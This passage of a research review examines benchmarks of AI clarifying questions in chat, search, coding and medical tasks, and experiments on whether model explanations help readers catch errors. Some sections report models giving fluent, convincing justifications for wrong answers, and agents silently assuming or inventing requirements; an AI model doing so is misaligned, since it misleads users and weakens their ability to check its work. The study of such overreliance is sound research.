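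It is harder to judge whether a clarifying question is good. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score questions from 0 to 5, and its scores correlated with people's at 0.66. But they instructed it to score how closely each question matched a reference question. If someone wants help with a report and the reference question is whether the report is academic or professional, a model that asks what the report is about will score badly, even though that information is also needed. GPT-4.1 also wrote roughly a quarter of the test requests and was one of the models being graded. For CLAMBER, Zhang and colleagues measured the questions' similarity to a reference and also had people rate their helpfulness. With the best prompting, people found 53 per cent of GPT-3.5's questions helpful.

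Labeling requests as ambiguous raises a more basic problem, because no judge can correct the labels. In AmbigQA, "ambiguous" means that annotators found more than one answer. It doesn't mean that the user would be unhappy with the most likely one, or that the model can give the others, which is why Tang and colleagues define ambiguity relative to a particular model.

Some labels in ClarifyMT-Bench are debatable for a different reason. The benchmark labels "Tell me about quantum computing" as needing a clarifying question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost marks for answering most requests of this kind. Many users would prefer a short overview they could follow up on. When the user planning a trip asks whether Japan is safe, the response labeled correct is another question about the itinerary, although the user has asked something clear and important. The RIFTS benchmark bases its labels on what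 users did next. This avoids relying on an annotator's opinion but has the difficulties described earlier.

Fixed labels are still useful for comparisons. They can show whether a model asks for clarification more often when a request is ambiguous than when it is clear, which Claude Haiku did not do. They can also show whether a change of instructions makes a model ask more selectively or just more often. They can't show how often a model should ask, since that depends on how much a question inconveniences the user and how much harm a wrong guess would do. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) adds that tests like CLAMBER examine one decision at a time and leave out what the model does with the user's reply and when it stops asking.

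Researchers can avoid the label by scoring the outcome instead. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) does this with a shopping task, in which a user refers to one of several similar items, such as jackets. The model can name an item or ask about one attribute, such as colour, and each question lowers its score by 0.1. A question is worth asking only if the reply could change which item the model chooses, so asking about colour when all the jackets are black would lower the score. The 0.1 penalty is arbitrary, but anyone who thinks users are more or less patient than it implies can change it and rerun the test.

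## Tests on long tasks in search, coding and medicine

When a chatbot misreads a short question, the user sees the wrong answer within seconds and can correct it. An agent, a model that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a search engine or a code editor, may build dozens of steps on a wrong guess before anyone looks at the result. The mistake can then be hard to find, because every later step may be sound in itself. Asking a question is also more likely to delay the work, since the user has probably turned to something else. A model's habits of guessing or asking in chat may therefore not suit work as an agent.

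Most tests of whether agents ask clarifying questions start from a complete task with a known correct result. Researchers remove a detail that the result depends on and give the detail to a simulated user, who reveals it only if the agent asks. They then compare the agent's success on the complete task, on the reduced task, and on the reduced task with the simulated user available. The fall in success when the detail is removed shows how much it mattered, and the recovery when the user is available shows how much the agent gained by asking. Researchers have less reason to dispute whether a question was needed, because they know what is missing.

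### Ambiguity inside a chain of searches

*When Search Agents Should Ask* introduced DiscoBench, a benchmark of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several searches to answer. Each search depends on the result of the one before. The researchers replaced precise descriptions with ambiguous or wrong ones at one to three points in each chain of searches.

One question begins with a game by the Chinese studio Pathea that won the bronze prize at a named awards ceremony. The agent must then identify the game's predecessor, that predecessor's publisher, another of the publisher's games, and finally a date in 2013. The rewritten version says only that the Pathea game "won an award", which is true of both *My Time at Sandrock* and *My Time at Portia*. An agent that picks *Portia* can still find a publisher and continue, because nothing in the later steps reveals the mistake. If the agent asks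 for clarification, the simulated user says the game won the bronze prize.

Other questions contain an invented fact, an unclear date or version, or an unclear standard. For example, a city with one of the "top three" beer festivals could be Munich or Harbin, depending on whether the list covers the world or China. Models often detected invented facts more easily, probably because their searches contradicted those facts. A search for Munich, by contrast, returns plenty of evidence that it has a beer festival.

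The researchers tested 11 models, first without mentioning ambiguity and then with a reminder to look for it and ask about it. They also gave five of the models unambiguous questions. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct for seven of the models.

| Model | No reminder | With a reminder | Unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1 | 50.2 | 71.4 |
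| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 53.1 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8 | 38.9 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5 | 38.9 | 74.4 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 16.1 | 24.2 | 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1 | 15.2 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3 | 14.6 | not tested |

The tasks contained 2.2 ambiguities on average, but without a reminder no model averaged more than 0.84 questions per task. Some agents went wrong before they reached the later ambiguities, so 2.2 is too high a target, but the models clearly asked too few questions. When they did ask, they usually asked about the right thing. About 95 per cent of Qwen3.6-Max's questions were on target, but it asked only 0.07 per task, so that figure is based on very few questions.

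Raising Doubao's reasoning effort from medium to high increased the share of ambiguous points it recognised from 37 to 47 per cent.

The study also compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous points that nine of the models all reached. Agents that guessed after three or fewer searches got past the point 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51.9 per cent for those that guessed after more than three searches and 93.4 per cent for those that searched and then asked. If the same rates applied independently at each of three ambiguous points, an agent that guessed after three or fewer searches would get through all three 18 per cent of the time, and one that searched and then asked would do so 81 per cent of the time.

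The researchers conclude that agents which keep searching have often noticed several candidates but fail to ask the user. That is plausible, but the extra searches may have done no harm, since agents presumably search more at difficult points. The average gap was also less than five percentage points. The advantage of asking is much larger, though the researchers chose ambiguities that a single clue would resolve.

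### Removing details from office and programming tasks

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro tests the repair of real programs.

A language model first marks the details in a task that could be removed. It labels each one as a goal, a constraint, an input or a piece of background, and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales. Criticality is how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and guessability is how easily the agent could work out the right value. The priority for removal is

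priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

If the user requires a particular name for the finished file, a wrong name fails the task and the agent can't work out the right one, so the priority is 1. The name of an input file may matter just as much, but the agent could find it by listing the folder, so the priority is 0.5.

The program can delete the detail or replace it with something vaguer. In one task, an instruction to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue becomes one to change their colour. Agents then attempt the reduced task several times. Pu and colleagues call the missing detail outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if the results vary and benign if the agents reliably succeed. These trials are a useful check on the scores, because a deletion may remove less than it seems to. In one payroll task, the program deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's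 total earnings but left the request for a column headed "Total Earnings".

The final set has 285 reduced tasks, all made by deletion. The table gives the average success rate for the models tested on each benchmark. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark | Complete task | Detail removed | Detail removed, agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
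| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking questions helped agents recover more than half of the loss on MCP-Atlas, a third on SWE-Bench Pro and a fifth on TheAgentCompany. The MCP-Atlas comparison is the cleanest because only that benchmark has one reduced version per original task. Even there, the researchers kept only tasks that three of the models had already solved, which slightly inflates the score for the complete tasks. When a missing detail was outcome-critical, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14 per cent of the MCP-Atlas tasks without a user to ask and 70 per cent with one.

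Individual models differed widely from one another. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 per cent of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent and its success rate stayed at 79 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and did not improve. GPT-5.2's gain may be partly an artefact of how the tasks were sorted. Without a user, it had solved none of the outcome-critical tasks and all of the others, which suggests that the researchers used its own attempts to sort them. If so, it might have solved some of the tasks it had failed on a second try, without asking.

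### Asking too much and asking too little

Pu and colleagues had a model judge look for faults in every attempt that included a question. GPT-5.2 was judged to have asked too much in 38 per cent of these attempts, compared with 8 to 22 per cent for the other models. Gemini 3 Flash was judged to have asked too little in 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro in 27 per cent.

The Claude models asked too little only slightly more often than GPT-5.2, at 25 per cent against 21. The judge also examined only attempts with at least one question, so it missed agents that never asked. How often each model asked is better evidence. On MCP-Atlas, half of the missing details were outcome-critical and a fifth were benign, yet GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in only 50 per cent.

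The researchers also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. When they described a user who was sitting and waiting for questions, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and the score rose by 16.7 points, about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions. A developer can therefore adjust how much an agent asks by telling it when the user is willing to be interrupted.

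### Three faults in programming agents

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) used GPT-4o to turn 750 short programming problems into 2,250 ambiguous requests. Each problem had three versions, one without the goal, one without a technical requirement and one with a loose term in place of an exact one. In one example, "process" replaced an instruction to add up the even numbers in a list. GPT-4o solved 89 per cent of the problems with full details and 9 per cent of the ambiguous versions. The drop is weak evidence about GPT-4o, since no programmer could reliably guess what "process" meant.

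Li and colleagues tested 11 agents and told them all to ask about anything unclear and not to guess, so the results don't show how often the agents would ask unprompted. Even with this instruction, some agents made silent assumptions. For example, an agent told to "clean up" some data might delete every row with a missing value without checking that the user wanted this. Others asked generic questions such as "Can you provide more details?", which leave the user to work out which details are missing. Others invented a constraint, for instance by saying they would assume the data was sorted. Li and colleagues found that silent assumptions were the most common fault when the agent had only one turn, but they don't report percentages for any of the three faults.

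It is debatable whether announcing an assumption belongs on this list. If a model writes "I will assume the data is sorted", a programmer can correct it in a few words, but only after noticing it, which is less likely if it comes with two hundred lines of code.

When allowed several turns, the best agent, GPT5-Coder, recovered 95 per cent of the missing technical requirements, taking an average of 1.5 turns for each. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64 per cent and took an average of 2.4 turns. GPT5-Coder tended to ask for several details at once, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the type of data first and about the sorting order only after the reply.

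Li and colleagues count asking everything at once as efficient, whereas Pu and colleagues' judge treated compound questions as a fault. The judge criticised the quality of the questions in 97 per cent of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any, mainly because they were compound. The better approach probably depends on the user. Someone about to leave for lunch would rather get four questions at once than come back to find the agent still waiting for an answer to the second.

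Both studies suggest that vague wording can hurt an agent's performance more than a missing detail. In a trial on TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 30 per cent of tasks when a detail was deleted but only 19 per cent when vague wording replaced it. ClarEval provides weaker evidence. GPT-4o solved 6.7 per cent of problems with a vague term and about 10 per cent of the others, but the agents recovered missing requirements about as well from vague terms as from the other two kinds of ambiguity. An agent may notice a missing detail and ask about it, but take "an appropriate color" as permission to choose one. Sometimes that interpretation is right, and a question about the exact shade would be tiresome.

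### Whether medical models ask for missing details

People who describe symptoms to a chatbot often don't know which details matter, so there is a strong case for the chatbot to ask questions before answering. The context-seeking items in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, test whether a model asks for important clinical details that are missing (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

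HealthBench Professional, a successor released in 2026, contains 525 cases based on clinicians' queries. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it grades the model's next reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that case. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, describes running the test on four models with and without a prompt that told them to ask focused questions about missing information, give guidance under explicit assumptions and check requests for mistaken premises. All four scored higher with the prompt, though the check for mistaken premises may account for some of the gain. Because the test ends with the model's reply, a model can earn credit for asking about allergies without having to use the answer.

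*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whole consultations. Clinicians wrote 333 cases, each with a simulated patient, a set of medical tools such as laboratory tests, and a list of topics the model must ask about. The model questions the patient, orders tests and records a diagnosis, usually within 32 steps. The table shows six of the 31 models.

| Model | Required topics asked about | Correct diagnosis | Every requirement met |
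|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.8% | 86.2% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.9% | 90.7% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 87.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.8% | 29.4% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.6% | 72.1% | 2.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.8% | 24.9% | 4.8% |

The last column is low mainly because models omitted required tests and other actions. Claude Opus 5 completed all of them in only 44 per cent of cases. The best models asked about roughly nine in ten of the required topics, but they could still miss at least one in many cases. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of raising each of four topics, it would raise all four only 66 per cent of the time. The scoring can also reward unnecessary questions, because a topic the patient has already mentioned still counts only if the model raises it.

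DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked almost as many of the required questions as GPT-6 Astra but diagnosed only 29 per cent of the cases correctly. When the researchers instead put the patient's history and symptoms in a single message, it diagnosed 64 per cent correctly. GPT-5.4, by contrast, scored 12.9 points higher in conversation, where it could also order tests. A model can evidently ask the right questions and still fail to use the answers, much as the models in the travel dialogues described earlier made mistakes with data they already had. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) describes a similar result from MediQ, a 2024 benchmark, in which directly prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

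The number of questions a model asks can be a misleading measure of how well it finds missing information. *PSEBench* (2026) gave models 1,362 patient-safety cases, each with a fact missing. The leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI asked about one question per case, while three models specialised for medicine almost never asked. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, asked four or more questions in most cases but recovered few of the missing facts.

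Whether models ask questions depends partly on their instructions. In a small test reported in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), models gave advice before seeking information in 9 of 12 first replies. When given a short instruction that contained no facts about the cases, they did so in none.

### How simulated users flatter asking

The simulated users in these tests reply at once, know the missing detail and never tire of questions. Real users may not know the answer, may misremember it or may be unavailable. Someone who remembered that Pathea's game won a bronze prize, for example, would probably have mentioned it in the original request. If users could answer only half of an agent's questions in DiscoBench and the agent guessed the rest, its success at ambiguous points would fall from 93 per cent to about 75 per cent, which is still well above the rate for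 guessing alone.

These scores also don't account for delay. The busy executive in Pu and colleagues' experiment existed only in the agent's instructions. An agent that stops at six in the evening to ask about a file name and gets its answer at nine the next morning would score the same as one that gets its answer in a second.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same airline and retail customers in 165 tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

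The simulated customers were more polite than real people and gave more information. A person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated customer would give a full name, an email address and an order number. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. The extra information favours agents that don't ask questions, because they receive details they should have had to request. Tests that withhold a detail until the agent asks are less affected, provided that the simulated user doesn't reveal it early. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) lists such early disclosure among the known failures of simulated users. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to coding, search or medicine. Their human participants were also playing a part.

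Some simulated users make asking look less useful than it is. Pu and colleagues' simulated user answers only questions about the deleted details and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement, although a real colleague could often help with other things. Li and colleagues used a script that recognises keywords. In a check of 200 exchanges, it missed five valid questions, typically because the agent had used unusual wording, such as "data hygiene" for missing values.

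Scores also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same agent's success rate differed by nearly nine percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Comparing agents within one study is therefore safer than comparing them across studies. When Fang and colleagues changed the model that played the patient, the ranking of the agents stayed broadly similar, though the leader changed. Thirty clinicians rated the simulated patients slightly more realistic than those in a set of reference conversations, but a conversation can seem realistic even if an actual patient would not have known the answers.

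*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) warns that automated health tests may overestimate how much models help people, because the tests assume that users know what to share. Researchers can avoid this assumption by scoring the decisions real people make after using a model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes one such randomised study, in which 1,298 UK adults read a medical scenario and chose a response ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. If a model fails to ask about a symptom, the person may make a worse decision, which lowers the score. But the score also falls when someone ignores good advice, so researchers can't isolate the effect of asking unless they give some participants a version of the model that asks more questions.

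## Experiments on whether explanations help readers catch errors

People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right. An explanation helps if it makes them more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. But it may just make every answer more convincing, which does harm when the model is wrong. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect recommendations from a language model. Researchers test which effect an explanation has by showing readers a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and recording which ones they accept.

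### Balanced verifiability

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a score for how well a model's justifications let a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They call this property error verifiability and the score balanced verifiability. They calculate it in four steps:

1. A rater sees a question and the model's answer, without any justification, and says whether the answer is correct.
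2. The same rater or another one sees the question and answer together with the justification, and also gives a verdict.
3. The researchers sort the cases into four cells, according to whether the answer was right and whether the verdict without the justification was right.
4. They find the share of correct verdicts with the justification in each cell, and average the four shares.

The averaging matters because most answers from a good model are right. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a rater who reads the justifications accepts every answer. The table shows how this rater would score, with invented numbers for the verdicts on the answers alone.

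| Model's answer | Verdict on the answer alone | Cases | Correct verdicts with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Right | Rejected | 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 4 | 0 of 4 |

The rater is correct in 90 per cent of cases but has caught no errors. Balanced verifiability is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.5, the same score as guessing. A rater who ignored the justifications and repeated the verdicts on the answers alone would also get 0.5, from (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4. To score well, the rater has to correct mistaken verdicts without changing the correct ones. However, a cell with six cases counts as much as one with 70, so a few unusual answers can change the score considerably.

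### Students and model judges

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition-style maths problems from the MATH500 collection. The 40 answers included ten from each cell. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with one, and never saw the same problem twice. The students were correct 83.6 per cent of the time without justifications and 80.9 per cent with them.

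With 152 judgments of each kind, the difference comes to about four judgments. This suggests that the justifications gave these students little help, but it doesn't show that they did harm. The students had to pass a test of checking model-written solutions to take part, and many could probably work out the answers themselves in the three or four minutes they had for each problem.

For the rest of the study, the researchers replaced people with three small models: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On the same 40 answers, justifications raised these judges' accuracy from 55 to 85 per cent when they had to reply at once, and from 85 to 91 per cent when they could reason first. Agreement between the models and the students reached a kappa of about 0.5 at best, which the paper calls high but many researchers would call moderate. The paper gives no figure for how well the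 students agreed with one another.

In the later tests, the judges could reason before giving a verdict when they saw only the answer, but had to give one immediately when they saw the justification. The scores therefore show how well a hurried reader does when relying on the justification, and a careful reader might do better.

### What training and scale change

Zhu and colleagues scored two small open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, at successive stages of training. The table gives Tulu's results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The last column shows, for wrong answers the judges had initially accepted, how often they rejected them after seeing the justification.

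| Stage | Answers that were right | Balanced verifiability | Initially accepted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| After example dialogues | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 |
| After preference training | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 |
| Final model | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 |

The paper concludes that training greatly improved accuracy while verifiability stagnated, but the results in its appendix are more favourable. Balanced verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between pre-training and the final version of both models on all four benchmarks, and most of the rise came from the example dialogues.

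Preference training made the judges more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Across both models and all four benchmarks, their accuracy fell in 14 of the 16 cells of wrong answers and rose in 14 of the 16 cells of right answers. The largest fall on wrong answers was from 0.717 to 0.602.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes the justifications of wrong answers more fluent, which removes cues that readers could have used to catch errors. Another possible explanation is that a model that has learned to solve the easy problems makes its remaining mistakes on hard ones, where any reader would have more trouble noticing them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare wrong answers to the same questions before and after preference training.

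The same problem affects the comparison between weak and strong models. On MATH500, OLMo 2 7B was right 33 per cent of the time and had a balanced verifiability of 0.765. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 was right 98.5 per cent of the time but scored only 0.567. However, DeepSeek-V3 made only about three mistakes per 200 answers, and those mistakes determined half its score. Some of them may have been on problems that were too hard for the judges or had a faulty answer key. A strong model can also score well, as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was right 90 per cent of the time and had the highest score of the seven models on this benchmark, at 0.833.

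A low score also doesn't mean that a model misleads people more often. Even if readers accepted every wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3, they would be misled on 1.5 per cent of the problems. OLMo was wrong on two-thirds of the problems, and the judges missed 9 to 29 per cent of those errors, depending on the cell, so they would accept a wrong answer to at least 6 per cent of all the problems. The score matters most to someone who needs to know whether a particular answer is one of the rare wrong ones.

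### Two ways of rewriting a justification

Zhu and colleagues then tried to raise the scores of three small models by rewriting their justifications while leaving the answers unchanged. Numbered steps, more formal language and shorter text all lowered balanced verifiability on GSM8K and had small, mixed effects elsewhere. Making the least confident justifications sound unsure typically added less than 0.02 to the scores.

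Two other methods worked better. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares the justification with several alternative responses to the same question, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the justification to make the doubtful steps visible. In oracle-rephrase, a model lists the claims in the justification, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The first model then inserts a note beside every claim that failed the check.

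| Method and benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect-and-rephrase, MATH500 | +0.040 | +0.024 | +0.061 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase, GSM8K | +0.027 | +0.048 | +0.083 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase, MMLU | +0.036 | 0.000 | +0.006 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase, TruthfulQA | +0.007 | −0.069 | −0.027 |
| Oracle-rephrase, MMLU | +0.086 | +0.066 | +0.045 |
| Oracle-rephrase, TruthfulQA | +0.069 | +0.038 | +0.026 |

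MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and TruthfulQA's questions tend to draw confident but false answers. Reflect-and-rephrase helped in maths but not reliably on these factual questions. When a model makes an arithmetic error, its other attempts may well avoid it, so comparing them exposes the error. If the model has learned a false fact, it may repeat it in every attempt.

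Both methods add information that the original justification lacked. The alternative responses take extra computing time, which a developer can pay for. The stronger checker is harder to justify, because a user with access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 could ask it the question directly. The method would make more sense with a checker that can verify claims but can't answer the question, such as a database of drug interactions. Zhu and colleagues did not test one.

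Notes that openly mark claims as incorrect also brought only modest gains. Of Llama's wrong MMLU answers that the judges had first accepted, they caught 29 per cent without the notes and 51 per cent with them. No people read the rewritten justifications.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The largest experiment with human readers also suggests a need for outside information. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

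An imaginary assistant called Theta answered every question but was right in only half the cases. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Each participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources. The researchers had checked that the sources were real and relevant.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' average accuracy |
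|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right. Without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. As a result, they slightly improved people's accuracy on average but made people less likely to catch errors. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

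The best combination of explanations and sources depends on how often the model is right. Theta was right half the time, and people were most accurate with sources alone. If they behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would be correct about 74 per cent of the time with both explanations and sources, compared with 69 per cent with sources alone. Adding explanations raises overall accuracy once the assistant is right more than about 57 per cent of the time. A developer of such an assistant who looked only at users' overall accuracy would therefore add explanations and might not notice that users were catching fewer errors.

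Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65 per cent of participants wrote a question they would like to ask if it had given only an answer, compared with 28 per cent if it had given an explanation but no sources. This may be one reason users checked or challenged only about a quarter of the answers in the logs described earlier.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the contradictory answers 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

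Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, though sources presumably help most when people open them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were correct 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who ignored the links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful already. Even 37 per cent is low, given that the pages were relevant and mostly accurate. In a separate study, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT opened sources much more often, perhaps because a researcher was watching.

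### Longer explanations and confident readers

Readers can find an explanation reassuring just because it is long. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Each person saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice on academic subjects or short trivia. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

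In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured how often people rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one; guessing would score 0.5. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

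In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three degrees of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and the degree of certainty.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without a real difference, were 25 in favour of a difference between long and short explanations and more than 100 in favour of one between short explanations and none. But long explanations did not help people spot errors. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, with a Bayes factor of about 4 in favour of no difference.

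The degree of certainty an explanation expressed also strongly affected readers, which suggested matching the wording to the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues kept only readers' estimates from cases where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these cases, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than they had with ordinary explanations. However, the researchers did not test the method on new readers, and people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

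Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no benefit from making unconfident justifications sound unsure. The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions ranging from low to high model confidence, so there was plenty of variation for the wording to convey, whereas Zhu and colleagues sampled randomly from each benchmark.

### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

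In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether reasoning traces and other explanations help people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves. The 125 participants had finished high school. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very demanding entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

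The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
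| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only the arguments for and against helped people judge both right and wrong answers. Their table doesn't fully support this. Summaries also helped people judge both, compared with showing the answer alone. Readers of the full traces accepted many more right answers than the answer-only group and no more wrong ones. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was lower with every kind of explanation than with none.

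Readers accepted wrong answers least often when given two-sided explanations, which makes sense because only these always included a reason for doubt. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent could easily be due to chance. The paper reports no significance tests on these figures.

People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They found the one-sided explanation helpful 83 per cent of the time and the full trace 57 per cent. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time and judged correctly 56 per cent of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they mostly rejected the answer and judged correctly 67 per cent of the time. A confused or rambling trace may be a sign that the model had difficulty with the question.

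### Finding a planted mistake

The most favourable result for explanations comes from *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), in which readers searched the reasoning for errors. The researchers had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, including plain step-by-step working, beginning with a plan, dividing the problem into smaller ones and filling in a general template. They planted a single mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some solutions.

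When 50 people looked for the mistakes, they found the faulty step in 95.5 per cent of the flawed solutions with plain working. They found it in 90.5 per cent of those that divided the problem into smaller ones, 57 per cent of those that began with a plan and 52 per cent of those that used a template. Plain working also produced the fewest false alarms. People reported an error in 7.7 per cent of the correct solutions with plain working, compared with 19 per cent of those that began with a plan and 21 per cent of those that divided the problem.

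These percentages are based on few judgments. Each person saw each format once in this part of the study, so 95.5 per cent is probably 21 out of 22. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers planted errors in the factual problems for only two of the formats, the template and the division into smaller problems. For the other formats, readers had to find mistakes only in arithmetic and logic.

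The task was easier than catching a chatbot's errors in everyday use. The solutions had about four steps, the participants knew that some contained a mistake, and each mistake was an explicit false statement. When a model goes wrong on its own, it may instead leave out an important consideration or start from an assumption that the reader shares, so no single step looks wrong.

Solutions with a plan were the most popular format, even though people found errors in them much less often than in plain working. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that, for maths word problems, readers found working designed around their needs more useful and easier to use than standard working, but were not significantly better at judging whether the answer was right. The redesigned working was also considerably longer. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought,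 a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites earlier work showing that highlighting can help users recognise correct answers but can also make incorrect ones more persuasive.

### Readers, tasks and kinds of explanation

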